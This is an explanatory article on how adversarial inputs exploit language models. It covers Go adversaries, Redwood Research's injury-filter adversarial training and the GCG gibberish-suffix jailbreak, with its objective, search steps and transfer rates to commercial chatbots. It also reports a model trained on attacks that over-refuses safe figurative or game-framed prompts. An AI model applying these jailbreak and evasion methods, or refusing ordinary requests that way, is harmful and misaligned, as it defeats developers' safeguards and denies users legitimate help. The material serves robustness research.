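# How general but sub-human language models are exploited by adversarial inputs

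## What it means for a general but sub-human model to be exploitable

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. A single model can translate a letter, write a program, summarise a contract and answer questions about medicine. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models as chatbots and as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Researchers and ordinary users have found many inputs that make the models fail in ways a careful person would not. A model may refuse a dangerous request but comply when someone adds a string of nonsense to the end of it. It may solve an arithmetic problem but get it wrong when someone adds an irrelevant sentence.

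An adversarial input is an input that someone chose in order to make a model fail. A blurred photograph that happens to confuse an image classifier causes an ordinary error, but the same photograph is adversarial if an attacker picked it out of thousands because it confuses the classifier. Robustness is how well a system performs on the worst inputs an attacker can find.

A general system is a single model that handles many unrelated tasks, unlike one built for a single task such as playing Go. A sub-human system performs worse overall than a capable person across the whole range of intellectual tasks, though it may outperform people on some of them. A pocket calculator, for example, is sub-human in this sense even though it is better than anyone at long division.

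### Average and worst-case performance

Suppose s(x) is a model's score on an input x, with 1 for a good answer and 0 for a failure. Average performance is the expected value of s(x) when x comes from ordinary use. Worst-case performance is the lowest value of s(x) over the inputs an attacker can send. The two can differ greatly. A model that fails on one ordinary input in a million is almost perfect on average, but an attacker who finds a failing input can send it repeatedly.

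Most benchmarks measure average performance, which has risen fast. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes worst-case robustness as lagging behind. Its examples include faint static that changes how a classifier labels an image and a distracting sentence that makes a language system answer wrongly, neither of which confuses people.

Every complex system fails on something, so a definition of robustness needs a standard for judging failures. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) considers a Go program robust if nobody can lead it into a losing blunder that a human would not make. It also measures robustness by how much computing power it takes to train an opponent that beats the program. Both standards apply to language models too. The failures of interest are those a careful reader would avoid,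 and they matter more the less computing power it takes to produce them.

### The argument of 2023

Many people have expected robustness to arrive by itself as AI improves. An adversarial failure looks like a stupid mistake, and a more capable system ought to make fewer of those. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, disputed this in March 2023 in an essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Set out as premises and conclusion, the core of it runs as follows:

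1. Systems with superhuman skill in one narrow domain are exploitable.
2. General systems with less than human skill, such as large language models, are exploitable too, even after their developers have trained them to resist attack.
3. Therefore neither skill nor generality is enough by itself to make a system robust.

The evidence on superhuman skill comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, the numbers set by training. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary won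 over 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It wins by letting KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo's network wrongly rates as safe, and then surrounding and capturing the ring. Human players have since learned this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

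There was much less evidence on language models in 2023. The essay leans mainly on one experiment, in which attackers could still get past a story filter trained never to miss an injury. It also draws on nearly a decade of research on attacking and defending image classifiers. Some defences for classifiers come with a proof that no change to the image below a set size can alter the answer. One of the best of these, DensePure, gave guaranteed correct answers on 77.8% of a standard image set for very small changes, and on 54.6% for changes three times as large, which are still too small for people to see. The best undefended classifier at the time scored 91.0% on unaltered images. The FAR.AI essay calls the loss of performance that comes with protection a "robustness tax", and infers that the most capable systems at any given time may be particularly vulnerable, since their developers will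 have avoided that loss.

FAR.AI was mainly concerned about AI systems that help train or check other AI systems. Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, a second model that has learned to imitate human judgements of quality. Training then pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. The attacker here is an optimisation process, which can exploit these mistakes without malice or much intelligence. The essay notes that reward models for language gave high scores to gibberish.

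### The gap in the argument

Skilled but narrow systems have proved exploitable, and so have general but sub-human ones. It does not follow that a system with both generality and human-level skill would be exploitable. The essay describes the most optimistic possibility as one in which general, human-level systems turn out to be naturally robust.

They gave a 20% chance that researchers solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution), a 45% chance that researchers solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever does. "Solved" means that attackers cannot, in practice, exploit systems to cause a catastrophe. This standard is lenient, since an AI that anyone could trick into giving up an extra tenth of its resources in a trade would still meet it. They therefore thought it 80% likely that the first transformative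 systems would fall short of even this standard. These figures are subjective estimates, not the results of a calculation.

The same essay also gives reasons for hope. General training on large amounts of data does make image classifiers harder to fool, and many known failures look like incompetence, which more capable systems should outgrow. KataGo, for example, is weak at positions that need careful counting. But people have general intelligence and evolved among others who tried to deceive them, and some still lose their savings to a cult. Improvements in machine learning help attackers as well as defenders. The essay gives the largest share to a late solution because it expects the money at stake after transformative AI to attract far more research on defence, with AI doing part of the work.

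Later work on Go has strengthened the claim about narrow systems. Tseng and colleagues regarded Go as a favourable place to achieve robustness, because the programs are so strong, an opponent can only make legal moves, and resisting an opponent is the whole point of the game. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a system learns from attacks found against it. One new adversary won 91% of games against the result, by a trick unrelated to the ring.
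- The researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other in turn. A fresh adversary, with under 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games, although it did worse when the defender searched more deeply.
- They built a Go program on a different kind of network. It lost to ring attacks as well, 78% of the time according to Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024).

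David Wu, who developed KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said that if the problem is hard to solve in a domain as simple as Go, there is little prospect of soon patching the similar problem in ChatGPT.

That inference is weaker than the Go result. Tseng and colleagues rule out the type of network as the cause and name self-play as a likely one. KataGo learned almost entirely from games against itself, and an opponent with the same blind spots seldom tests them. Language models learn first from text by millions of different people, so they may escape this weakness. KataGo proves that a system with superhuman skill can still have a crude, easy exploit, but experiments on language models are needed to show whether they have one too.

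To settle the larger question, the FAR.AI essay also proposed plotting robustness against model size or training data, as researchers already do for capability, and comparing the slopes. The gap widens with every new model if capability climbs faster, and eventually closes if robustness does. No such curves existed in 2023, but experiments that vary model size and thinking time have since begun to produce them.

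### How a language model takes in text

A language model takes numbers as input, so a program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The network turns these numbers into vectors, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. At ordinary settings, the same question can therefore get different answers.

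A language model can take any sequence of tokens as input, including sequences that no person would write. A Go player chooses from at most 361 points for each stone, while a typical vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different strings of twenty tokens. Training covers a tiny fraction of these strings and doesn't directly constrain the model's behaviour on the rest.

Instructions and data also share a single stream. A chat application joins the developer's instructions, the user's message and any web page or file the model needs into one sequence. Special markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give some parts more authority than others, but nothing in a standard network enforces this learned habit. With a database, by contrast, a careful programmer sends the command and the customer's details separately, so if a customer types a command into the surname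 box, the database stores it as a surname and doesn't run it. A language model receives an order hidden in an email in the same form as an order from the user. A prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions placed in text it reads, against the wishes of its user or developer. It is called an indirect prompt injection if the instructions come from outside content such as a web page, an email or a file.

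Developers take a network that has learned to continue text and train it further on examples and ratings of good behaviour, including refusals of harmful requests. After this, a request for help with a crime makes the opening words of a refusal very probable, but the knowledge needed to answer mostly remains in the network. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. It works by making some other opening more probable than the refusal. Developers often add separate filters that check inputs and outputs, but many of these are also neural networks and open to the same kinds of attack.

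Attackers have used these properties in several ways.

| Family of attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Optimised strings | Runs a search for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes the model comply when it is added to a request |
| Persuasion and role-play | Wraps a forbidden request in an argument, a story or an invented character |
| Distracting text | Adds irrelevant sentences to a question so that the model answers it wrongly |
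| Hidden instructions | Places orders in a web page, email or file that the model will process for somebody else |
| Images | Changes a picture too slightly for people to notice, or puts misleading words in it |

The families differ in what the attacker needs. Many searches for optimised strings are white-box attacks, which use the model's weights to work out which token change helps most. Persuasion is a black-box attack, which requires only sending inputs and reading outputs. An attacker without the target's weights can also develop a string on another model and hope that it transfers, i.e. that it also works on the target.

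### Attack success rates and repeated attempts

Studies of these attacks report an attack success rate, which can mean the share of single attempts that succeed or the share of targets on which at least one of several attempts succeeds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the second meaning, measuring the share of harmful requests for which any response within the allowed number passes as a success. A rate measured this way rises with the number of attempts, even if the attack gets no better.

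The arithmetic is short. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an attack works once in a hundred tries (p = 0.01), ten tries give about a 10% chance of at least one success. The chance that a hundred tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so a hundred tries give a 63% chance of at least one success. Three hundred tries raise it to 95%. If the developer makes the model ten times as resistant (p = 0.001), the attacker needs a thousand tries to get back to 63%. That many tries is a real obstacle for a person typing by hand, but a program may finish them in an afternoon.

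The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that the result of one doesn't affect the next. Real attacks depart from these assumptions. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts. An attacker does worse if the provider closes their account after twenty suspicious messages, or if they repeat an identical input to a model with its randomness turned off, since the answer will be the same each time.

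The formula also applies to only one request at a time, and requests differ in difficulty. If half of a set of requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do, the average for a single try is 1%, as before. But after a hundred tries on each, the attacker has succeeded on about 43% of the requests, where the formula gives 63%, and no number of tries will raise the figure above 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this in jailbreak attempts using 159 harmful prompts on 2024 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. The success rate on each individual prompt followed the formula, but the average over all prompts rose much more slowly because a few prompts were very resistant. Putting an average p into the formula therefore overstates how many requests an attacker eventually gets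 through.

Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer, without any jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023 and that is well below human level. None of the requests produced a harmful answer when sent once. When they sent each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature, a second AI model used as a judge flagged at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training had made harmful answers improbable without excluding them. The figure of one half is uncertain because the judge had 100 chances to make a mistake on each request, and some of the answers were incoherent.

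The choice of judge can matter more than the attack. In the same study, a crude judge that only checked for common refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0% for requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The AI judge, which also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing, gave 2.7%. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final answers were just the request translated back into English. A success rate means little without knowing what it is a share of, how many tries the attacker had and which judge was used.

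### Where the label "sub-human" stands in December 2026

Language models of 2022 to 2024 were sub-human. They wrote fluently and knew a great deal, but struggled with tasks that took a skilled person more than a few minutes. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as their target partly because they judged that the best language models were still worse than people at many tasks.

The label "sub-human" is only partly true of the best models of December 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tracks progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced this measure, which stood at about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported up to 27 hours for public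 models, on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The figure doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks. Models have also proved mathematical results that had been open for decades.

The models are weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI ability and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the designs useful and that the models scored arguments less well than people did. Within a year, however, the newest models had moved from clearly below METR's bar for test design to borderline above it. OpenAI's results for its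 own agents are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compared the company's system to a research intern who can carry out well-defined tasks while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

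All of these are measures of average performance. A model that completes a 27-hour task half the time may still follow an instruction hidden in a web page, and METR's figure doesn't measure this. A successful attack on a 2022 model confirms that general systems of modest ability are exploitable, which FAR.AI already took as a premise, whereas one of the best 2026 models is much closer to the case FAR.AI left open, in which the system attacked is both general and as capable as a person.

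## A story filter trained never to miss an injury

The main evidence on language models in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* came from *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022). The team, most of whom worked at the non-profit AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, set out to build a system that would continue stories without ever injuring a character. Fictional injuries stood in for any act so serious that an AI system must not do it even once. The team hired people to find injuries that the system let through, trained it on what they found, and measured how much harder the next failure was to find.

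### Adversarial training

Adversarial training alternates between attack and repair. An attacker searches for inputs on which a model does badly, and the developer then trains the model on those inputs with the correct answers attached. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, give the standard form, in which the developer minimises a maximum:

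min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input and y for the right answer. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over inputs. The attacker picks the change δ to the input, from a permitted set Δ, that raises the loss most. The developer adjusts the weights to keep the average loss low even after these changes. Ordinary training leaves out δ and minimises the average loss on unaltered inputs.

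In work on images, Δ usually contains only changes too small to see. Such a change can't turn a cat into a dog, so the right answer stays the same and a computer can run the whole search by itself. Redwood allowed any passage as an attack, as long as a reader would agree that someone got hurt. A program can swap words until a filter's score falls, but a person must then check that the injury is still there. Ziegler told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that if some other model could make that check, the team should have used that model as the filter. So people led the search, and the team used the failures they found in place of the true maximum in the formula.

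### The task and the filter

The system received three sentences from a story and had to add a fourth without introducing a new injury. An injury meant harm at least as bad as a cut or bruise to a living person or animal, on the most natural reading of the text. Illness and death counted, as did news that an earlier wound was worse than it had seemed. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an outside account, mentions eight pages of guidance on hard cases, which counted hurting a vampire as an injury but not hurting a zombie.

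The system used two models. The generator, which wrote the sentences, was GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that the team had trained further on amateur fiction from fanfiction.net. The team mistakenly used only the first part of an alphabetical archive, so a great many of the stories were about Alex Rider, a teenage spy.

The filter was a version of the language model DeBERTa with 304 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the generator. The team trained it on 166,210 passages that people had labelled, so that it could estimate the probability that a passage's last sentence contained an injury. It was a weak model even for 2022. It could not write or converse, and it read far less well than an adult. All the attacks and adversarial training applied to this filter, and the generator stayed unchanged.

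To continue a story, the generator wrote a sentence and the filter estimated the probability that it contained an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the generator tried again, up to a hundred times. The team set the threshold at about 0.2%, after looking for the strictest setting that left the stories about as good as before. When contractors compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss in quality.

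At this setting the filter wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, which mattered little because a story can continue in many ways. The "robustness tax" that FAR.AI described for image classifiers was therefore close to zero here. Ziegler expected it to be much higher for tasks with few good answers, where a system can't discard so many.

### Three rounds of attack

In the first round, contractors wrote passages on a web page that showed them the filter's score. They could submit a passage if they believed it contained an injury and the score was below 5%. Surge AI, a company that supplied many of the contractors, reports that euphemisms and double negatives failed. Poetic descriptions of wounds sometimes worked, as did a trick the company calls logical misdirection, in which the text says that only a certain action can prevent an injury and then mentions that nobody took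 it. This round added 1,492 passages to the training data, and labellers judged that 46% of them contained an injury.

For the second round, the team used GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model from 2020, to reword the hand-written passages with new names and details. They kept the versions that the filter still let through, and people checked whether each one still described an injury. This produced a lot of data quickly, since reading a passage takes much less time than inventing one. The round added 12,514 passages, about a fifth of which described an injury.

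In the third round, the team gave each contractor a violent passage and a tool to help rewrite it so that it was still violent but scored low. The tool highlighted the words with the most influence on the score, which it found by calculating how fast the score changes as the numbers that represent each word change. Clicking on a word opened a list of replacements that suited the sentence, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The contractor chose among them and made sure the injury was still there. In one recorded session, a passage's score fell from 67% to 0.2% in 23 minutes. The tool made this a white-box attack, because calculating a word's influence requires the filter's weights. The round added 4,904 passages.

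The team trained four filters: the original, and a new one for each round using all the attacks up to that point. They kept the number of training passages the same by replacing ordinary passages with attacks, so any difference between the filters came from the kind of data and not the amount.

### Harder to attack, no better on ordinary text

Contractors then used the tool to attack all four filters over fourteen working days. Each day the team randomly assigned every contractor a filter without saying which, and other contractors checked that the injuries were real. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool. The results for the original and last filters are below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

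| Measure | Original filter | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless ordinary passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Training on attacks roughly doubled the attacker's work. The last filter caught most of the passages that had beaten the earlier ones, while passages that beat the last filter usually beat the earlier ones too, so training had fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. The last filter's remaining failures also seemed milder to a researcher who rated ten passages per filter without knowing which filter each had beaten. Still, training on nearly 19,000 additional passages added only 13 minutes to the time a person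 with the tool needed to beat the filter.

The figures for ordinary text show none of this. The team collected 100,033 new passages from the story archive and the generator, and people found injuries in 2,447 of them. The original and last filters each missed two of these, and the filter from the first round missed three. From these numbers alone, the original filter would seem almost perfect, and training on attacks would seem to have made no difference.

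The attacks barely show up in the average because passages like them are rare in ordinary text. Many were very strange, and a kind of passage that occurs once in ten million may not appear in a test of a hundred thousand. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 0.003% of the sentences that got past the original filter would contain an injury. Someone reading the output at random would have to read about 33,000 sentences to find one, while a contractor with the tool took 13 minutes.

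The test on ordinary text also had too few misses to show an improvement. The strict threshold had already cut them to two before any adversarial training. If training had halved the true failure rate, the expected number of misses would have fallen from two to one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two passages that the last filter missed were also borderline under the definition. In one, somebody tells a man that he didn't look so good the last time they met, and he may have been hurt, ill or drunk. The other only implies that someone died in the past.

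### The team's later verdict

Ziegler told Filan in August 2022 that the results were "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for a far more reliable filter. In September, Ziegler gave a harsher assessment in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, posted on the forum LessWrong under the name dmz (2022). The team had wanted a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and Ziegler wrote that they had fallen "well short of that target". Ziegler also regretted the tone of the first announcement, which had given a misleading impression of how much the team had achieved.

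The post reports a failure much worse than most the contractors had found. Nate Thomas, one of the paper's authors, spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a passage in which a man dies suddenly and unmistakably. The scene starts as a tender moment in a garden, and after the death the man's last words turn into a list of security measures. The filter put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, well under the threshold. Astral Codex Ten quotes several passages that follow the same pattern, with a romantic opening, a very brief act of violence and then text from an unrelated genre. It attributes this to the filter having so many other ways to classify the passage that the violence hardly registers.

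The contractors had seldom produced anything so blatant because their instructions discouraged it. The team had asked them to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do this was to make the injury doubtful. In the final test, a miscommunication had also removed the option "unsure", so labellers had to answer yes or no even in doubtful cases. The 26 minutes in the table are therefore the time it took to find a failure that was often mild or debatable, not the time it takes to find a serious one. The training data also contained few serious failures for the filter to learn from.

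Ziegler also doubted that the doubling showed a general improvement in spotting injuries. Many contractors had found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly, and the team had updated the filter only once while collecting passages with the tool. A filter trained on such data can learn to flag a certain style of writing without getting better at spotting injuries in other styles. Ziegler suspected that this explained much of the measured gain.

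A follow-up check in the same post is consistent with that suspicion. When the team raised the threshold from 0.2% to 50%, the filter classed over 99% of a set of tool-made passages as harmless, although people had labelled most passages of this kind as injurious. Training had evidently raised some of these scores above 0.2%, but the filter still failed to identify the injuries. Ziegler attributed this to the model being too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples.

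Larger models also learn quirks of the attacks they are trained on. In *CHASE* (June 2026), a language model trained on another model's attacks refused more than 70% of prompts that used figurative language or presented a safe request as a game or story. *CHASE* attributes this to a rule of thumb the model learned from the attacks, many of which were framed as fiction. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that, like Redwood's filter, score text. Training them against word swaps made those attacks harder but didn't reliably protect the models against inserted text.

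Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to the average in the formula. Training can make a model resist the worst changes to its training examples, but a fixed set of examples covers very little of what people might write. Models trained this way may refuse an elaborate attack string but comply when someone rewords or translates the request. Hu and colleagues worked with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, far larger than Redwood's filter but still sub-human.

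Even so, dmz thought the team's own mistakes could explain the outcome, and so did not see the project as proof that adversarial training fails. The lessons were to train on the worst failures, to update the filter after every small batch of attacks so that old tactics stop working, and not to expect a project with many flaws to achieve robustness in a hard setting.

### A larger model and the same passage

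Quintin Pope, a commenter on the post, gave Thomas's passage to GPT-3, a general model well below human level. GPT-3 answered incorrectly when Pope asked it directly whether the text contained violence or injury. When he asked it to go through the text step by step, it found nothing in the first three sentences and identified the injury in the fourth. The exact wording mattered, since a more common phrase for eliciting reasoning often led to confused answers.

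Thomas replied that the result was unsurprising, because the passage had been found by searching for failures in one particular filter, and a different model might well classify it correctly. To compare the two, someone would have to attack GPT-3 with the same tool and see how long it took to find a failure. Pope answered that GPT-3 had also failed when asked directly, perhaps because the pleasant opening distracted it too. Pope was interested that GPT-3 corrected its answer when it reasoned in steps.

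Thomas is right that the test measures whether one attack transfers to another model. A model can pass it and still have many vulnerabilities of its own. But neither of them gave much weight to the result of the direct question. A passage designed to beat a 304-million-parameter filter also beat a much larger general model, with no further search. This suggests that the two models shared a weakness, though one passage is limited evidence.

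Nobody in the thread attacked the step-by-step version. Pope pointed out that GPT-3 would reason and then answer yes or no, which would leave the tool with no score to push down. One could ask it many times and count how often it said yes. Sam Marks, another commenter, suggested training a scoring layer to read the passage and the model's reasoning, so that the tool could again calculate each word's influence.

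### How much the filter can show about general models

The filter is a weak stand-in for the general systems that the FAR.AI essay was about. It began as a network trained broadly on text, but the team then tuned it for a single job. In FAR.AI's terms, it was neither superhuman nor general. The contractors also wrote the fourth sentence themselves, and many of their sentences were ones the generator would almost never have proposed. Defeating the filter this way is easier than making the whole system write an injury.

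Ziegler and colleagues thought it likely that many failures came from the filter's limited ability and that a larger model would do substantially better. But they expected to remain in "qualitatively the same situation", because the best models of 2022 still failed to understand many things that people understand. They didn't train a larger filter to check. Their reason supports the prediction that a larger filter would also have failures, but it doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find one. A filter that took half a year to break would be far more useful than one that took half an hour, even though the two situations would be qualitatively the same.

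The reason also weakens as models get better at understanding text. Ziegler told Filan that mistakes a system makes because it is "too dumb" should become rarer as AI improves. Astral Codex Ten asked whether the project had failed because the model wasn't capable enough, and pointed to a passage in which a character must press a button to save her legs from a falling crate and runs out of time. The filter failed to infer that the crate then hit her legs. If all its failures were like that, the experiment would have little bearing on the best models of 2026, which seldom miss such an obvious implication.

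Thomas's passage doesn't fit this explanation. It states outright that the man died, so understanding it takes no inference, and the filter caught nearly every injury in ordinary stories. GPT-3 could find the death, but only when told to look at each sentence separately. The surrounding text seems to have stopped both models from using an ability they had, and greater ability alone wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

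Only an attack on larger filters could show how much size helps. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) attacked filters for a single forbidden topic, using far more capable though still sub-human models. Filters using GPT-4o handled an unfamiliar kind of request better than filters using smaller models, but every defence the researchers tried failed against at least one attack.

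## Meaningless strings that switch off refusals and carry over between models

Redwood's tool could rank word swaps by their effect on the filter's score, but a person had to choose among them because the passage still had to describe an injury. Someone attacking a chatbot's refusals, by contrast, can leave the harmful request unchanged and add any text to it, since no addition should make the model help with a crime. The added text doesn't have to make sense, so a computer can run the whole search. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built such a search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, producing the first strong automated attack on general chat models. They developed short strings of near-gibberish on small open models, and the same strings made GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other commercial chatbots comply with requests they normally refused.

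### Weak searches and false reassurance

A month earlier, automated attacks on text had looked weak. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried two existing search methods on Vicuna, an open chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA model. The better method got Vicuna to produce a chosen toxic phrase in only 8% of cases, even when the attacker controlled 30 tokens.

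The searches could have failed on Vicuna because the model was robust or because the search methods were poor. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the same methods on puzzles with known solutions. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produce a very unlikely token, then tested whether the methods could find any input with the same effect. The better method solved 11% of the puzzles, and 31% when it had ten times as many tokens to work with. Since the methods missed attacks that existed, their failure on Vicuna was little evidence that it was robust. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would break text models too.

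### The objective and the search

The search that Zou and colleagues built, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), doesn't aim at a particular harmful answer. Many different answers would do, and a string tuned to one of them would be useless for other requests. GCG looks instead for a suffix that makes the model open its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun to comply usually carries on. In symbols, it minimises

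L(s) = −log p(t | r, s) = −[log p(t₁ | r, s) + log p(t₂ | r, s, t₁) + … + log p(tₘ | r, s, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)]

Here r is the request, s is the suffix, and t is the agreeing opening, made up of tokens t₁ to tₘ. Each p is the probability the model gives to a token after everything before it. L is zero if the model is certain to open this way, and it grows as the opening becomes less likely. The opening restates the request as well as agreeing to it, because if the target were only a word of agreement, the search might find a suffix that changes the subject, and the model would then agree to something harmless.

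The suffix is 20 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Vicuna, there are 640,000 ways to change a single token, too many to try at every step. GCG therefore works in rounds:

1. It calculates the gradient of L at each position, which estimates how much each possible replacement token would lower L, and shortlists the most promising ones.
2. It picks several hundred swaps from the shortlists at random and runs the model on each to get the true value of L.
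3. It keeps the best swap and starts the next round.

The second step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while replacing one token with another is a jump. To find a universal string, the program minimises the sum of L over many requests, and over several models if the string is meant to transfer. It starts with one request and adds another each time the string works on all the requests so far.

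Little of this was new. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also used gradients to shortlist swaps and then scored them, but only at one position chosen in advance. GCG compares swaps at all positions, and Zou and colleagues found that this small difference determined the outcome on the harder of their two targets.

### Success rates in 2023

Those targets were Vicuna-7B and Llama 2-7B-Chat, open models with about seven billion parameters each and well below human level. Zou and colleagues wrote AdvBench, a set of 500 instructions to do something harmful, on subjects such as cybercrime, discrimination and misinformation. They optimised one string per model on 25 of the instructions and tested it on 100 others. An attack counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction. The strings worked on 98% of the new instructions for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2. AutoPrompt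 matched the 98% on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama 2.

When each request instead got its own string on Llama 2, only 56% of the requests succeeded, so a string that had to work for 25 requests was more effective than one optimised for a single request. A defence paper, *AnchorRep* (2026), reports a similar pattern in how GCG strings carry over to other requests. Strings that ended their search with a high L, and so had failed by the search's own measure, worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, against 46.3% for strings with a low L. *AnchorRep* suggests that a long search fits the string to the wording of one request, while a shorter search finds a cruder effect that applies more widely.

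To test the commercial models, Zou and colleagues optimised two strings on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and a third on these two plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They made a fourth by joining the first three end to end. They then sent the strings with 388 new requests. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded.

| Model | Request alone | String optimised on four models | At least one of the four strings |
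|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column allows up to four attempts per request, so it overstates what a single string can do. PaLM-2's figures are also higher because the researchers drew eight answers each time and counted a success if any of them complied. Still, the attacker never had access to these models' weights, and most of the models almost never complied with the plain request. One of the researchers also reworded the readable part of the requests that still failed on GPT-3.5, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them.

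GPT-4 was the most capable model in the table and one of the best in the world at the time, though still sub-human. The results date from 2023, and developers have long since replaced the models tested. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing, and expected the strings they printed to stop working.

Zou and colleagues attributed the transfer partly to Vicuna's training on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image classifiers had already shown that attacks pass easily between a model and its copies. This would account for the high success rate on GPT-3.5. It also makes the low rates on newer models hard to interpret, since Claude 2 may have been more robust than GPT-3.5 or just less like Vicuna. But copying can't explain why strings from Vicuna and Guanaco worked on PaLM-2 and Claude 1,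 which came from other companies. Zou and colleagues suggested that models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses.

### Transfer to later models

Other researchers soon found the transfer less dependable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment with 13 open models. They optimised three strings on each set of models that Zou and colleagues had used, and measured how much the strings raised the share of harmful answers. Some strings worked on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B.

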